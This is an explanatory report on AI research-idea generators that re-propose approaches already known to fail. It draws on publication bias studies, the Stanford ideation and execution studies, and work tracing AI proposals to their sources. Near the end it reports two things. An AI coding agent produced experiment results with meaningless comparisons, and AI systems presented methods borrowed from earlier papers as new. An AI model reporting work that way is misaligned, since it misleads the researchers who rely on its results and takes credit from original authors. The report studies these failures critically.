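# AI-generated research ideas that rediscover failed approaches

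## How an AI system can propose an approach that has already failed

An idea generator is an AI system that writes research proposals. It is usually a language model with access to a literature search. It may be part of a research agent, a larger system that also runs experiments and uses the results to choose its next step. Developers have built many idea generators since 2024, and one system can generate hundreds of hypotheses before anyone tests one. Some of these hypotheses repeat approaches that earlier researchers tried and abandoned. An approach is a general way of trying to solve a problem that many specific research ideas can share. A dead end is an approach that researchers tried or analysed and found not to work under stated conditions. Rediscovering a failed approach means proposing a dead end as promising without knowing that it failed.

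### Ego depletion as an example

Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, calls this "confident rediscovery" and illustrates it with ego depletion, the psychological theory that self-control draws on a limited resource, so people who have just exerted it on one task do worse on the next. Chauhan imagines a user who asks an AI system in 2026 for behavioural interventions that improve self-control. The system searches the literature and finds the original claim, many follow-up experiments and review articles that treat the effect as real. It then proposes interventions based on ego depletion, and an automated judge scores the proposal highly for its novelty, social relevance and citations.

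The search in this example misses a large replication. *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Hagger and Chatzisarantis, 2016) pooled results from 23 laboratories that ran the same experiment on a total of 2,141 people. The researchers preregistered the study, meaning they fixed its method and analysis before collecting data. Hagger and Chatzisarantis's earlier meta-analysis of published experiments, cited in their commentary *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications* (2016), had put the effect at d = 0.62, where d is the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. The replication found d = 0.04 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.15).

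Chauhan constructed this example to illustrate a mechanism and did not test the request on any AI system. Ego depletion is also an unusually well-known failure. In *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue*, the psychologist Michael Inzlicht, a long-standing critic of the theory, describes it as the textbook example of flawed science that the replication crisis exposed. That verdict probably appears many times in a language model's training data, and the model might well mention it without any search. The example better illustrates what could happen with an obscure failure that a single group reported in a single place, or that was never reported at all. The model would not have to invent anything to propose the failed approach, and every citation in the proposal could be genuine.

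### Where knowledge of a failure drops out

A typical idea generator works in four steps. First, it turns the user's request into a search query, retrieves the documents whose text most resembles that query, and places them in a language model's prompt. The model then proposes candidate ideas, often many for one request. Next, an automated novelty check searches earlier work to decide whether each idea is new. Finally, a language model acting as a judge ranks the ideas that pass, and the best go to a human reader or directly to a research agent. If the system runs in a loop, this ranking also determines which ideas the next round builds on.

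Sometimes nobody writes up a failed approach, so an AI system cannot learn about the failure in training or find it through search.

In other cases someone published the failure but the search does not return it. Chauhan's plausible explanation is that a query stating a hypothesis tends to resemble the abstracts of papers that support it, while a report of a null result may describe methods and absent effects in different words. Authors also tend to leave negative findings out of titles, abstracts and keywords, which are the parts of a paper that standard literature searches cover. Restricting the search to recent work would not reliably help. The meta-analysis *How does ego depletion reduce sports performance in athletes?* (June 2025) and *How does ego-depletion affect the reemployment intention of county public sector retirees?* (October 2025) both still start from the model of self-control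 as a limited resource. A system that read only these two papers would have good reason to think the theory was in normal use.

The search may also return a report of the failure that the model then fails to take into account. The evidence for this is indirect. Chauhan cites a 2025 study by Peters and Chin-Yee in which language models' summaries of scientific papers overgeneralised the findings in 26% to 73% of cases, and were nearly five times as likely as human summaries to broaden a claim. A summary that omits the conditions of a finding can easily omit the caveat that it did not replicate. Chauhan also cites work by Thelwall and colleagues, who had ChatGPT-4o-mini write 6,510 quality reports on 217 papers that had been retracted or had raised similar concerns. None of the reports mentioned these problems, but the model may have missed the retraction notices rather than ignored them.

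These losses need different fixes. Better search helps when the system did not find a published failure, and better instructions or a better model may help when it found the failure but ignored it. Only a person or an agent who writes things down can help when the failure was never recorded.

### Publication bias

In most fields nobody can count the failures that leave no trace, because the studies are never published. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, found a group of studies in which this was possible. Time-sharing Experiments in the Social Sciences, a programme funded by the US National Science Foundation, runs survey experiments for researchers selected through peer review and archives every experiment. It requires each study to have a sample large enough to detect the effect being studied. Franco and colleagues traced what became of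 221 of these studies from 2002 to 2012.

About 60% of the studies with strong results were published, compared with 20% of those with null results. Researchers never wrote up 65% of the null results, which accounts for most of those that went unpublished. Once they had written a study up, the strength of its results made no significant difference to whether it was published. This tendency for successful results to be published more often than failures is known as publication bias, and the unpublished results have long been called the "file drawer".

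Franco and colleagues also read 26 detailed emails from researchers who had obtained null results and written no paper. Fifteen had given up because they thought null results had no chance of publication, and nine had moved on to other projects. The other two, whose experiments had not worked, later published papers supporting their original hypotheses with data from smaller convenience samples. An AI system that searched the journals would find these positive results but could not learn about the better-powered experiments that had failed earlier.

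Published results skew positive in other fields as well as social science. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites a review by McGreivy and Hakim of 82 articles that applied machine learning to equations of fluid flow. Of these articles, 93% claimed to beat standard numerical methods, and 79% of those claims rested on comparisons with weak baselines. The paper also cites a comparison by Scheel and colleagues between ordinary psychology papers and Registered Reports, a format in which the journal commits to publishing a study whatever it finds. Results were positive in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports, though part of that difference may come from the kind of hypothesis that people choose to test in Registered Reports.

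### The null result gap

Chauhan proposes a measure of how far a literature overstates success, the null result gap, with the symbol Δ. It is the share of hypotheses that the literature presents as successful, minus the share that hold up:

Δ = P(presented as successful) − P(holds up)

Both probabilities are for hypotheses in the published literature. For psychology, Chauhan puts the first at 0.92 and the second at 0.36, which gives Δ = 0.56. Chauhan also estimates about 0.60 for drug discovery and 0.35 for cancer biology.

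These figures are rough, as Chauhan acknowledges. The 0.36 comes from *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015), in which a large group of psychologists repeated 100 published studies and found statistically significant results in 36% of the repetitions. Chauhan assumes the 0.92 without giving a source, but it is close to a figure in *“Positive” Results Increase Down the Hierarchy of the Sciences* (Fanelli, 2010), which classified 2,434 papers from 20 disciplines and found that 91.5% of those in psychology and psychiatry reported support for the hypothesis they tested, compared with 84% across all disciplines. Among the 100 studies that the Open Science Collaboration repeated, however, 97% had originally reported significant results, and using that number widens the gap to 0.61. The 0.36 also depends on how one defines holding up. If a study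 holds up when the original and the repetition together show a significant effect, 68% do, and the gap shrinks to 0.29. That criterion assumes that the original results were unbiased, which is generous in this setting. The gap is therefore clearly positive, but its size depends heavily on the definition of holding up.

A more basic limit of Δ is that it counts only hypotheses that made it into the literature, so it does not directly include the 65% of null results that nobody wrote up. Those results affect Δ only indirectly, because chance successes go uncorrected when related failures are unpublished. If researchers in a field published every true success and no failures, the field's null result gap would be zero, but an idea generator that drew on its journals would still have no protection against repeating what did not work. Δ measures overstated successes, and measuring missing failures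 would require something like the archive Franco and colleagues used.

Chauhan then argues that an AI system amplifies the gap. He assigns a multiplier to each of three stages, 1.4 for retrieval, 1.3 for generation and 1.2 for evaluation, which gives a product of about 2.18. More cautious multipliers give 1.52 or 1.33. Chauhan chose the values by rough analogy with other findings, and nobody has measured them in a working idea generator. Some of the analogies are loose. For example, the evaluation multiplier rests partly on evidence that language-model judges favour whichever answer comes first, which is weak evidence that they favour positive findings. Every multiplier is also defined as at least 1, so the product could never have shown a reduction, even though a search tool that deliberately looked for failed replications would deserve a value below 1. The calculation assumes that the biases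 compound, which is reasonable to expect, but does not show that they do.

### Kinds of failure

Even a system that finds every relevant failure has to decide what each one rules out, and that depends on how the approach failed.

An argument can show that an approach cannot work. For example, Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837 that no construction with straightedge and compass can trisect every angle. Such an argument holds as long as its premises do, so anyone who wants to reopen the approach should look for a premise that does not apply to the new case.

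Other approaches fail in a sound test, where the researchers used enough data and suitable measurements, carried out the plan properly, and did not find the expected effect. This result is good evidence against the approach under the conditions tested, and weaker evidence the more other conditions differ from those.

A third group of approaches fails because of poor execution, such as too small a sample, a bug in the code or badly chosen settings. These approaches might work if tested properly. If a researcher records one as a failure, it becomes a false dead end. This term covers any approach recorded as failed when the cause was a bug, noise, bad settings or conditions that have since changed.

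Finally, researchers drop many approaches without finding out whether they work, so their stopping is very little evidence that an approach does not work. Funding runs out, a student graduates, or another project looks more exciting. Nine researchers gave Franco and colleagues a similar reason, that they had turned to other work, and one of them called the findings "pretty inconclusive".

Lee offers a classification that overlaps with this one. Type A is a methodological failure, such as an inappropriate statistical test or an underpowered sample. Type B is a substantive null result, where a sound experiment has a negative outcome. Type C is ambiguous because nobody can tell whether the effect is absent or the execution was at fault. Types A and B correspond to poor execution and to failure in a sound test. Type C describes the state of the evidence more than the failure itself, but it is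 a useful addition because much real failure looks ambiguous from the outside. Lee has no category for approaches that people refuted by argument or simply dropped.

Lee thinks that Type B results are almost always worth publishing, but that Type A failures are worth publishing only when the mistake is common enough for a warning to help others avoid it. Lee also suspects that unsorted failures could do more harm than good, and proposes an experiment to test this. Language models would predict the outcomes of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials from prompts that include related failures. One condition would add an analysis of what caused those failures, and another would leave it out. Lee has not run this experiment and calls the classification preliminary and untested.

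Type A and Type B can be hard to tell apart, as ego depletion shows. In their commentary, Hagger and Chatzisarantis defend their replication as a fair test, which would make it Type B. Roy Baumeister, who originated the theory, argues in *The Triumph of Ego Depletion* that the replication mostly failed to deplete people and so did not test the theory, which would make it Type A. The dispute is about details of the task, in which participants had to press a button when a word contained the letter "e", unless another vowel stood next to it. Critics objected that self-control means overriding habits, and that participants had never formed a habit of responding to every "e".

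A second large project did not settle the matter. Vohs and colleagues, in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (2021), tested 3,531 people in 36 laboratories and found a nonsignificant d = 0.06 in their planned analysis, though an exploratory analysis that ignored the exclusion criteria gave a significant d = 0.08. Englert and Bertrams, in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion* (2021), objected that one of the outcome measures, which asked people to guess such things as the number of seeds in a watermelon, had nothing to do with self-control. They took no side on whether the effect exists, which amounts to a Type C verdict.

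Then Dang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) made the first task much harder and longer in *Revisiting Ego Depletion*. After 30 to 40 minutes of demanding work, 2,078 participants in 14 samples showed a clear effect, with d between 0.31 and 0.35. Inzlicht accepts this result but considers it ordinary mental fatigue, and says it does not support the many older studies that used tasks of a few minutes. Hagger and Chatzisarantis had themselves written in 2016 that they believed in a real phenomenon resembling fatigue, and that the short-term version was in doubt.

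Chauhan's description of ego depletion as a "known-falsified hypothesis" is therefore too strong. The failed hypothesis is the narrower one that a few minutes of self-control measurably impair performance on the next task. An AI system would be rediscovering a failed approach if it proposed an intervention on that basis, but not if it proposed rest breaks after 40 minutes of hard concentration. A system told in its prompt only that ego depletion is false would reject both proposals. Baumeister says that human reviewers similarly rejected papers with positive findings on the grounds that everyone knew the effect was not real. He is a party to the dispute and gives no figures, but the risk is real for any list of failures that leaves out the conditions under which they occurred.

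### Repeated failures, copied ideas and independent discovery

A proposal can overlap with earlier work without repeating a failure. An idea generator may copy a method from an existing paper and present it as new, a problem researchers have studied by tracing AI-written proposals back to their sources. If the original method worked, the copy probably will too. The copying still harms the original authors, who lose credit, and misleads readers, who think the method is new.

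Two people can also have the same idea independently, as Newton and Leibniz did with calculus, so a close match between two ideas does not by itself prove copying. With a language model, it is harder to tell copying from independent discovery, because the earlier paper may have been in the model's training data even if the system never retrieved it.

A proposal repeats a failure if someone has already tried the approach and it failed, regardless of where the system got the idea. The system may copy the approach from a published paper or arrive at it without exposure to the earlier attempt, but whoever runs the experiment wastes the same effort. Detecting the repetition requires knowing the earlier outcome, not just having the text that would reveal copying. As Lee points out, a researcher whose predecessor failed and published nothing never learns that the work was redundant.

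Retrying a failed approach is not always a mistake. Dang and colleagues returned to ego depletion knowing that the large replications had found almost no effect. They expected a different result because they thought the earlier tasks had been too weak, so they used stronger ones. This report uses the term "rediscovery" for proposals made without knowledge of the earlier failure, which therefore contain no reason why the approach should work this time.

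### Automated alignment research

Alignment research looks for ways to make AI systems behave as intended. In automated alignment research, AI systems do part or all of this work, including proposing methods, running experiments and deciding what to try next. Such a system can repeat a failed approach many times in parallel, and it lacks the informal conversations through which human researchers learn what did not work.

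This doesn't mean that someone should write every failure down. Lee argues that leaving failures in the file drawer made sense because, for a long time, it was easier to try something again than to find out whether anyone had already tried it. In Lee's view, language models have reversed this by making search easy. But research agents also make it easier to try again, at least where an experiment takes hours and a computer can score the result. Whether AI has done more to ease searching or retrying will vary from one kind of alignment problem to another. The questions are whether automated alignment research needs explicit failure records (written entries on what was tried, what happened, why, and under which conditions the finding holds), what those records should contain, and whether they would save more work than they take.

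## Expert ratings of AI ideas, and what happened when the ideas were carried out

In most evaluations of idea generators, an expert or a language model scores only the proposal. Two linked studies from Stanford University also tested ideas by having researchers carry them out. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked experts to rate AI and human ideas without telling them which were which. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then paid researchers to carry out 43 of those ideas and had other experts rate the finished projects.

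The AI ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from June 2024, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. The design is still useful because experts judged the same ideas before and after anyone tested them, so readers can see what each kind of judgement can reveal about repeated failures.

### How the Stanford idea generator worked

Every idea had to be a new way of prompting language models on one of seven topics: social bias, coding, safety, multilingual tasks, factual accuracy, mathematics and uncertainty. Si and colleagues chose prompting because prompting projects need little computing power, which made it practical to carry out the ideas later.

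The system first collected papers on a given topic. Claude wrote a series of queries to Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, and retrieved up to 120 papers. It then scored each one on whether it was relevant, reported computational experiments, and was interesting enough to inspire new projects. These criteria may have disadvantaged reports of failure. Si and colleagues excluded surveys and analysis papers, which are natural places to explain why a family of methods does not work, and a model may give a paper about a failed method a low score for inspiring new projects.

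Claude then wrote 4,000 short "seed ideas" for each topic, on the theory that only a few would be good and that a later step could find them. The prompt contained six worked examples and the titles of the ideas generated so far, with an instruction not to repeat those ideas. Half the time, it also contained the titles and abstracts of ten retrieved papers. It never contained the body of a paper, where authors are more likely to mention approaches that failed.

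To remove duplicates, a small model converted each seed idea into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. The system then compared the embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, and dropped any idea that scored above 0.8 against an earlier one. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas on each topic remained. The number of distinct ideas levelled off as generation continued, so a longer run would mostly have added duplicates. Anthropic later saw its alignment agents' ideas become less varied too.

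Even 200 probably overstates the number of distinct approaches. In the examples that Si and colleagues published, "Quantum Superposition Confidence Prompting" and "Quantum Superposition Prompting" counted as distinct because their similarity was only 0.77. Both have a model consider several answers at once, by analogy with quantum mechanics, and estimate its uncertainty from the result. "Fractal Uncertainty Decomposition" and "Semantic Fractal Decomposition", which both split a question into ever smaller parts and combine the model's confidence in each, scored 0.81 and so counted as duplicates.

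This repetition is within one generator's output and does not show that any of the ideas repeated earlier human work. But if the approach behind a cluster of similar ideas does not work, a system without a record of the first failure may test that approach several times under different names.

Claude expanded the surviving seed ideas into full proposals, and an automated filter removed about 1% of these for lack of novelty or feasibility. Claude then compared the remaining proposals in pairs over five rounds, with one point for each win, to choose the best. Si and colleagues had tested this ranking method on 1,200 submissions to ICLR 2024, a machine learning conference. Shown one accepted and one rejected paper, Claude picked the accepted one 71.4% of the time. Conference acceptance is only a loose guide to whether a method works, and the ranker did worse on unexecuted ideas, agreeing with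 the experts' ratings 53.3% of the time when Si and colleagues later compared them. Guessing would give 50%.

### The blind comparison

The study had three conditions, each with 49 ideas:

- **Human ideas.** Forty-nine researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that studies how computers handle language, wrote one proposal each.
- **AI ideas.** These were the proposals that the automated ranker put at the top.
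- **AI ideas with human reranking.** Chenglei Si, the lead author, chose the best proposals from the generator's output by hand. Only about a third of these were also among the ranker's choices.

A language model rewrote all the proposals in one style, and Si checked that the human proposals kept their content. In a small test, experts who tried to tell AI ideas from human ideas were right half the time, no better than chance. Seventy-nine reviewers, 24 of whom had also written ideas, then wrote 298 reviews. Nobody reviewed their own idea or one from their own institution.

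Several reviews of the same idea are not independent, and some reviewers are stricter than others. Si and colleagues therefore ran the comparison three times, treating each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. They used Welch's t-tests for reviews and ideas, and one-sample t-tests on the differences within each reviewer's scores. The p-values below, which they corrected for multiple comparisons, compare each AI condition with the human ideas.

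| Score (1–10) | Data point | Human ideas | AI ideas | AI ideas with human reranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Review | 4.84 | 5.64 (p < 0.01) | 5.81 (p < 0.001) |
| Novelty | Idea | 4.86 | 5.62 (p = 0.03) | 5.78 (p < 0.01) |
| Novelty | Reviewer | baseline | +0.94 (p < 0.01) | +0.86 (p < 0.01) |
| Feasibility | Review | 6.61 | 6.34 (p = 1.00) | 6.44 (p = 1.00) |
| Feasibility | Idea | 6.53 | 6.30 (p = 1.00) | 6.41 (p = 1.00) |
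| Feasibility | Reviewer | baseline | −0.29 (p = 0.36) | −0.08 (p = 0.74) |

The reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel, however the ratings are counted. They also rated them as slightly less feasible, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

The human ideas were not the writers' best. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it in the top 43% of their past ideas. The reviewers also disagreed a lot. When Si and colleagues used half of the reviewers to pick the best and worst quarter of the ideas, the other half agreed 56.1% of the time. By the same measure, agreement was 71.9% for ICLR submissions, where reviewers could see results.

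These reviewers' overall scores for ideas correlated strongly with their novelty scores (0.73) but only weakly with their feasibility scores (0.10).

### Ideas that reviewers had seen before

The review form's instructions were to judge novelty against all papers that had appeared online before July 2024. A novelty rating therefore depends on what the reviewer has read or can find. If twenty students had tried a prompting method without success and never written it up, it would look just as new to a reviewer as a method nobody had thought of.

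Selecting ideas for novelty might make this problem worse. Prompting experiments are easy to run, so if a sensible idea is missing from the literature, people may have tried it and not published the failure. A system that selects unfamiliar ideas would then collect more of these unrecorded failures. Neither Stanford study tests this, but it is a reason not to treat a high novelty score as evidence that an approach is untried.

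In 80 of the 298 reviews, reviewers linked to existing papers to explain why an idea was not novel, though this count covers both human and AI ideas. One reviewer complained that an AI proposal seemed to lack "awareness of what has been previously tried". This comment illustrates failure to follow existing best practice, which Si and colleagues list among the common weaknesses of AI ideas.

They also published eight proposals with all their reviews, four by the AI and four by people. The clearest case of a reviewer recognising an AI idea is "Semantic Divergence Minimization", in which a model checks whether each step of its reasoning stays close to the key concepts in the question and rewrites any step that has drifted. Three reviewers gave it 8, 4 and 3 for novelty. The reviewer who gave it 8 had not seen similar work, while the one who gave it 3 considered it very similar to existing self-critique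 methods and unlikely to do much better. All three gave it only 3 for expected effectiveness.

This approach had been tried before, but the reviewer did not call it a dead end. The reviewer said that versions of self-critique were already in common use, especially for mathematics, and objected that one more variant would add little.

The comment closest to identifying a dead end was about a human idea, which aimed to improve translation into languages with little training data by putting longer passages in the prompt. One reviewer gave it 1 for novelty and argued, citing an earlier paper, that a model's ability to translate depends on its training data, so prompting could help only to a limited extent. If that is right, the limit applies to the whole approach. But another reviewer gave the same proposal 7 for expected effectiveness. Experts who see only the proposal can disagree about whether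 an approach is exhausted, and they can propose such approaches themselves.

People also copy existing work. Si and colleagues collected 50 human ideas, then rejected one because it essentially paraphrased an existing paper's abstract. The novelty ratings were not designed to catch copying, and other researchers have since asked experts to look specifically for the sources of AI-written proposals.

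### Carrying the ideas out

In the execution study, participants named their preferred topics, and Si and colleagues gave each of them a random idea from those topics without revealing whether a person or an AI had written it. Of the 66 people who joined, 43 finished, 24 with AI ideas and 19 with human ideas. Nearly all the others left for personal reasons. Si and colleagues stopped one project because the idea was too vague to carry out without inventing the method.

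Participants had three months to run the experiments and write a four-page paper. They spent an average of 94 hours on each AI idea and 113 on each human idea, with an overall average of 103. Fifty-eight reviewers, who also did not know the source of the ideas, then wrote 181 reviews of the papers and code.

The participants could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. They made about three changes per project, such as using newer models or adding stronger baselines (existing methods used for comparison). One AI idea called for a dataset that did not exist, so the participant had to leave that dataset out. Six AI ideas called for human raters, whom the participants replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. This made some projects less convincing, but excluding all six did not change the main result.

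The next table shows the four scores that reviewers gave both before and after execution. Reviewers predicted effectiveness before execution and judged it from the results afterwards. Si and colleagues calculated the changes from unrounded scores. The p-values are from tests of whether scores for AI and human ideas changed by different amounts.

| Score (1–10) | AI: idea → project | AI: change | Human: idea → project | Human: change | p-value |
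|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 → 4.73 | −1.05 | 4.91 → 4.90 | −0.01 | 0.025 |
| Excitement | 5.65 → 3.90 | −1.76 | 4.40 → 4.48 | +0.08 | 0.001 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 → 4.13 | −1.88 | 4.83 → 4.78 | −0.05 | 0.003 |
| Overall | 5.38 → 3.41 | −1.98 | 4.60 → 3.97 | −0.63 | 0.004 |

The AI ideas lost their lead on every score and finished below the human ideas, but it is less certain that they were actually worse. The human projects were significantly better on excitement, effectiveness and overall score if every review counts as a separate data point. But each project had four or five reviews, so it is safer to count each project once, and then none of the final differences is significant.

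Ratings fell partly because reviewers had more to criticise. When they read only a proposal, they often assumed that the method would work. One reviewer wrote that an AI idea for reducing bias would make a solid project if the experiments succeeded, but that the method might equally prove ineffective. Once reviewers had the results, they could see weak performance, missing baselines and heavy computing requirements. One project, "Empathetic Cascading Networks", did not clearly improve on a basic prompt with an instruction to show empathy.

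The fall in novelty is harder to explain, because running an experiment does not change whether someone had the idea before. Reviewers of the projects could count work published up to December 2024, five months later than the original cut-off, but the same was true for the human ideas, whose novelty scores hardly changed. A full paper may make a method's similarity to earlier work easier to see, and disappointing results may also make an idea seem less fresh. Changes in a project's novelty score correlated with changes in its scores for excitement (0.74) and effectiveness (0.43). The study cannot separate these explanations, so the lower novelty scores are not evidence that reviewers had discovered earlier attempts.

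Experts' ratings of the ideas barely predicted how the projects turned out. The correlation between expected and actual effectiveness was 0.17 for the 24 projects based on AI ideas and 0.02 for the 19 based on human ideas. These figures are imprecise because the samples are small, but they give little reason to think that expert ratings alone would filter out approaches that fail.

### What an unsuccessful project leaves unknown

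On the reviewers' scale, an effectiveness score of 3 means a method was mostly on par with the baselines, and 5 means mixed results with small gains. AI ideas averaged 4.13 and human ideas averaged 4.78, so the typical project from either source did not clearly work.

Many of the disappointing results could reflect the experiment as much as the idea. Reviewers also scored the soundness of each project, and the AI projects averaged 4.73 while the human projects averaged 5.38. A score of 5 means "somewhat unsound", with notable gaps in the method or experiments. A failure record that included these results without describing such weaknesses could wrongly mark some methods as dead ends.

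Even a sound negative result would not show that an idea had failed before. Perhaps nobody had tried the method, or someone had tried it and either published somewhere the reviewers did not know or told no one. The execution study was not designed to distinguish these cases. In Si and colleagues' account of the changes participants made, no participant discovered that the idea had already failed elsewhere.

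To measure how often AI systems rediscover failed approaches, researchers could then take the ideas that failed in sound tests, search for earlier attempts at them, and ask people who work on the topic what they had tried but never published. They would need to do the same for the human ideas, because the rate for AI ideas means little without a human rate to compare it with.

One of the human projects deliberately returned to an earlier approach. It aimed to stop a language model from revealing dangerous knowledge, without retraining it, by telling it to act as though it had forgotten. The proposal acknowledged that earlier research had explored this approach, and suggested dividing the job among several copies of a model, which would sort the questions, answer or deflect them, and check the replies. Reviewers gave the proposal 4.0 for expected effectiveness.

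The finished project received 7.0. The new system reduced a model's accuracy on questions about dangerous cybersecurity knowledge from 49.5% to 24.6%, about the same as guessing among four options. Accuracy on a test of general knowledge fell only from 61.3% to 58.4%. An earlier prompting method had reduced accuracy on the dangerous questions almost as far, to 26.7%, but had cut accuracy on the general test to 41.7%. A record of that earlier method would have helped this project if it described the prompt and included the measured damage, but would have discouraged it if it contained only the conclusion that prompting a model to forget damages its general abilities.

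Having an AI system run the experiments would make it cheaper to test ideas, but the first attempt showed how this could produce bad records. In the 2024 study, Si and colleagues had an agent write code for 60 AI ideas. The code ran for 35 of them, and in six cases the new method scored better in the agent's own evaluation, but inspection showed that some of the comparisons were meaningless. For one idea about detecting malicious prompts, the baseline only looked for words such as "ignore" and "pretend". For another, the agent never measured detection. Coding agents have improved greatly since, but a system that saves such results automatically still needs a way to check that the experiment tested the idea.

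### Ratings by scientists who know the problem

In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (2026), Bao, Wu and colleagues collected expert ratings on a much larger scale than earlier studies. They invited the scientists who wrote 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to judge AI ideas about their own research questions. A language model extracted each preprint's research question and background, leaving out its hypotheses, and 26 models then proposed their own. In all, 6,749 scientists provided 25,139 sets of ratings for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and willingness to adopt the idea.

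These raters may know about failures that nobody else does. A scientist who has spent two years on a question may have tested the AI's hypothesis and left the negative result out of the paper. That scientist would presumably give the hypothesis a low probability of being true. But the four scales do not separate "I tried this and it failed" from "this seems unlikely to me". Also asking whether the scientist had already tried the idea, and what happened, would have produced direct evidence about rediscovery.

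The scientists also had different priorities from the Stanford reviewers. Their willingness to adopt an idea depended more than twice as strongly on its probability of being true as on its novelty. They favoured ideas that resembled their own, rating them more probable and feasible but less novel. A rating from someone so close to the question is well informed, but it also reflects that person's attachment to a particular answer. Automated judges were a poor substitute, since no model's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on any scale.

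*Towards a Medical AI Scientist* (2026) reports a smaller evaluation, in which human experts compared its system's ideas with those of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro without knowing the source. The experts found the system's ideas more consistently innovative and mature. They judged ideas on novelty, maturity, ethicality, generalisability, utility and interpretability, but not on whether someone had already tried the idea and failed.

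Bao and colleagues also update the 2024 finding about duplicates. Models that answer without extended reasoning still produced very similar hypotheses for the same question, even when different companies had built them. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, differed more from one another and covered a wider range. This result compares different models, whereas the Stanford figure of 200 in 4,000 describes repeated output from one model. Still, it suggests that the narrow range of ideas seen in 2024 was partly due to the models of the time.

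### A preference for combining existing work

A wider range of ideas can still lean heavily towards one kind. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) identified four to eight earlier works that probably led to each of 11,683 published papers in machine learning and natural science. They gave the titles and abstracts of those works to nine models and asked each model for a new idea. GPT-5.4-mini, one of the nine, then sorted the human and AI ideas, including its own, by the research gap they addressed and the kind of method they proposed. Two of the researchers had checked its labels on a sample of 150 papers.

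The models mostly wanted to connect things. Between 47.1% and 64.2% of their ideas started from the observation that some areas of research were disconnected, compared with 12.1% of the human ideas. Between 22.5% and 38.7% proposed a synthesis of existing methods, compared with 5.1%. Chen and colleagues also measured how evenly the ideas were spread across the seven kinds of gap, using normalised entropy:

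H = −(1 / log₂ 7) × Σ p log₂ p

p is the share of ideas in each category, and H is 1 when all seven categories are equally common and 0 when every idea falls into a single category. Human ideas scored 0.93, and the models' ideas scored between 0.55 and 0.76.

The comparison is not quite even, because the human ideas come from finished papers. Researchers may also begin with many plans to combine A with B, then drop or reframe the ones that do not work. Some of the gap could therefore come from comparing unfiltered AI ideas with human ideas that had already been tested and revised. The study does not measure how often the AI ideas fail, or whether anyone had tried them before.

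Even so, the preference affects which failures would be most useful to record. When a model proposes combining two methods, the literature may show that each works separately, and a novelty check may find no paper that combines them. Someone may have tried the combination and seen no improvement, but such results tend to go unpublished.

### Few proposals that something will not work

Bao and colleagues also looked for null hypotheses, which predict no effect, difference or relationship. Their abstract states that no model spontaneously proposes them, but the detailed results are a little weaker. Scientists proposed null hypotheses infrequently, and every model did so less often. Even the two systems that could search the web rarely proposed one.

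Bao and colleagues think publication bias is the most likely explanation, because it leaves few examples of that kind of reasoning in models' training data. This is plausible, but they did not test it by changing a model's training data. The human hypotheses also came from completed preprints, whose authors may have known that they had found no effect when they wrote the hypothesis.

Proposing a null hypothesis is different from knowing about a failure. A model could recall that a treatment had failed in three trials and still propose a positive hypothesis about another treatment. The finding is relevant because an AI system that rarely predicts no effect will rarely design a study to check whether an accepted approach works at all. Human researchers ran the large ego-depletion replications for that purpose.

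Published null findings may also be getting rarer. Bao and colleagues searched the abstracts of papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025 for claims of no effect. The share of papers without any such claim had been falling, but it rose in both fields after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. It rose more in medicine, where AI use is more common. They attribute the reversal to language models. The timing is consistent with that explanation but does not prove it, and people who write with AI may phrase their abstracts more positively while reporting the same results in the body. Even so, an idea generator that reads only titles and abstracts, as the Stanford system did, would miss the negative findings.

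## A search for the sources of AI-written research proposals

The Stanford reviewers judged how novel each idea was. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, instead asked experts which existing work some of the same ideas resembled. They gave 13 experts 50 research documents written by AI systems, told them to presume plagiarism, and asked them to look for papers with the same methods. In 24% of the documents, the experts found that the AI system had paraphrased or significantly borrowed its method from earlier work, and that work's authors agreed.

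### The documents and the scale

Gupta and Pruthi produced 36 of the documents themselves by running the Stanford idea generator on 12 topics, including machine translation, speech processing and formal proofs. To save money, they generated about 500 seed ideas per topic instead of 4,000. This still left 138 distinct ideas per topic, compared with about 200 in the original study.

The other 14 documents were examples published by the developers of two systems. Four were the AI proposals printed in the Stanford study. Ten were papers by The AI Scientist, a research agent that generates ideas, runs experiments and writes up the results. The Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the agent in 2024.

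Twelve experts each received five of the new proposals and assessed the three closest to their own field, often spending over an hour on each one. One of the twelve also worked with a thirteenth expert on the published examples. Gupta was one of the thirteen and had assessed ten of the published examples in an early exploration that led to the main study.

When an expert gave a document 4 or 5 on the five-point scale below, Gupta and Pruthi asked the source paper's authors to check the score. They obtained checks for 18 documents.

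| Score | Meaning | All documents | Checked by source authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | The method matches one or two earlier papers step by step | 9 (18%) | 7 (14%) |
| 4 | Much of the method combines parts of two or three earlier papers | 9 (18%) | 5 (10%) |
| 3 | The method is fairly similar to earlier work, but does not correspond to a few specific papers | 16 (32%) | 4 (8%) |
| 2 | The method slightly resembles earlier work and is mostly new | 14 (28%) | 2 (4%) |
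| 1 | The method is completely new | 2 (4%) | 0 |

The 24% consists of the 12 documents that still had a score of 4 or 5 after the source authors' check. Six more had a score of 4 or 5 that no source author had confirmed, and including them gives 36%.

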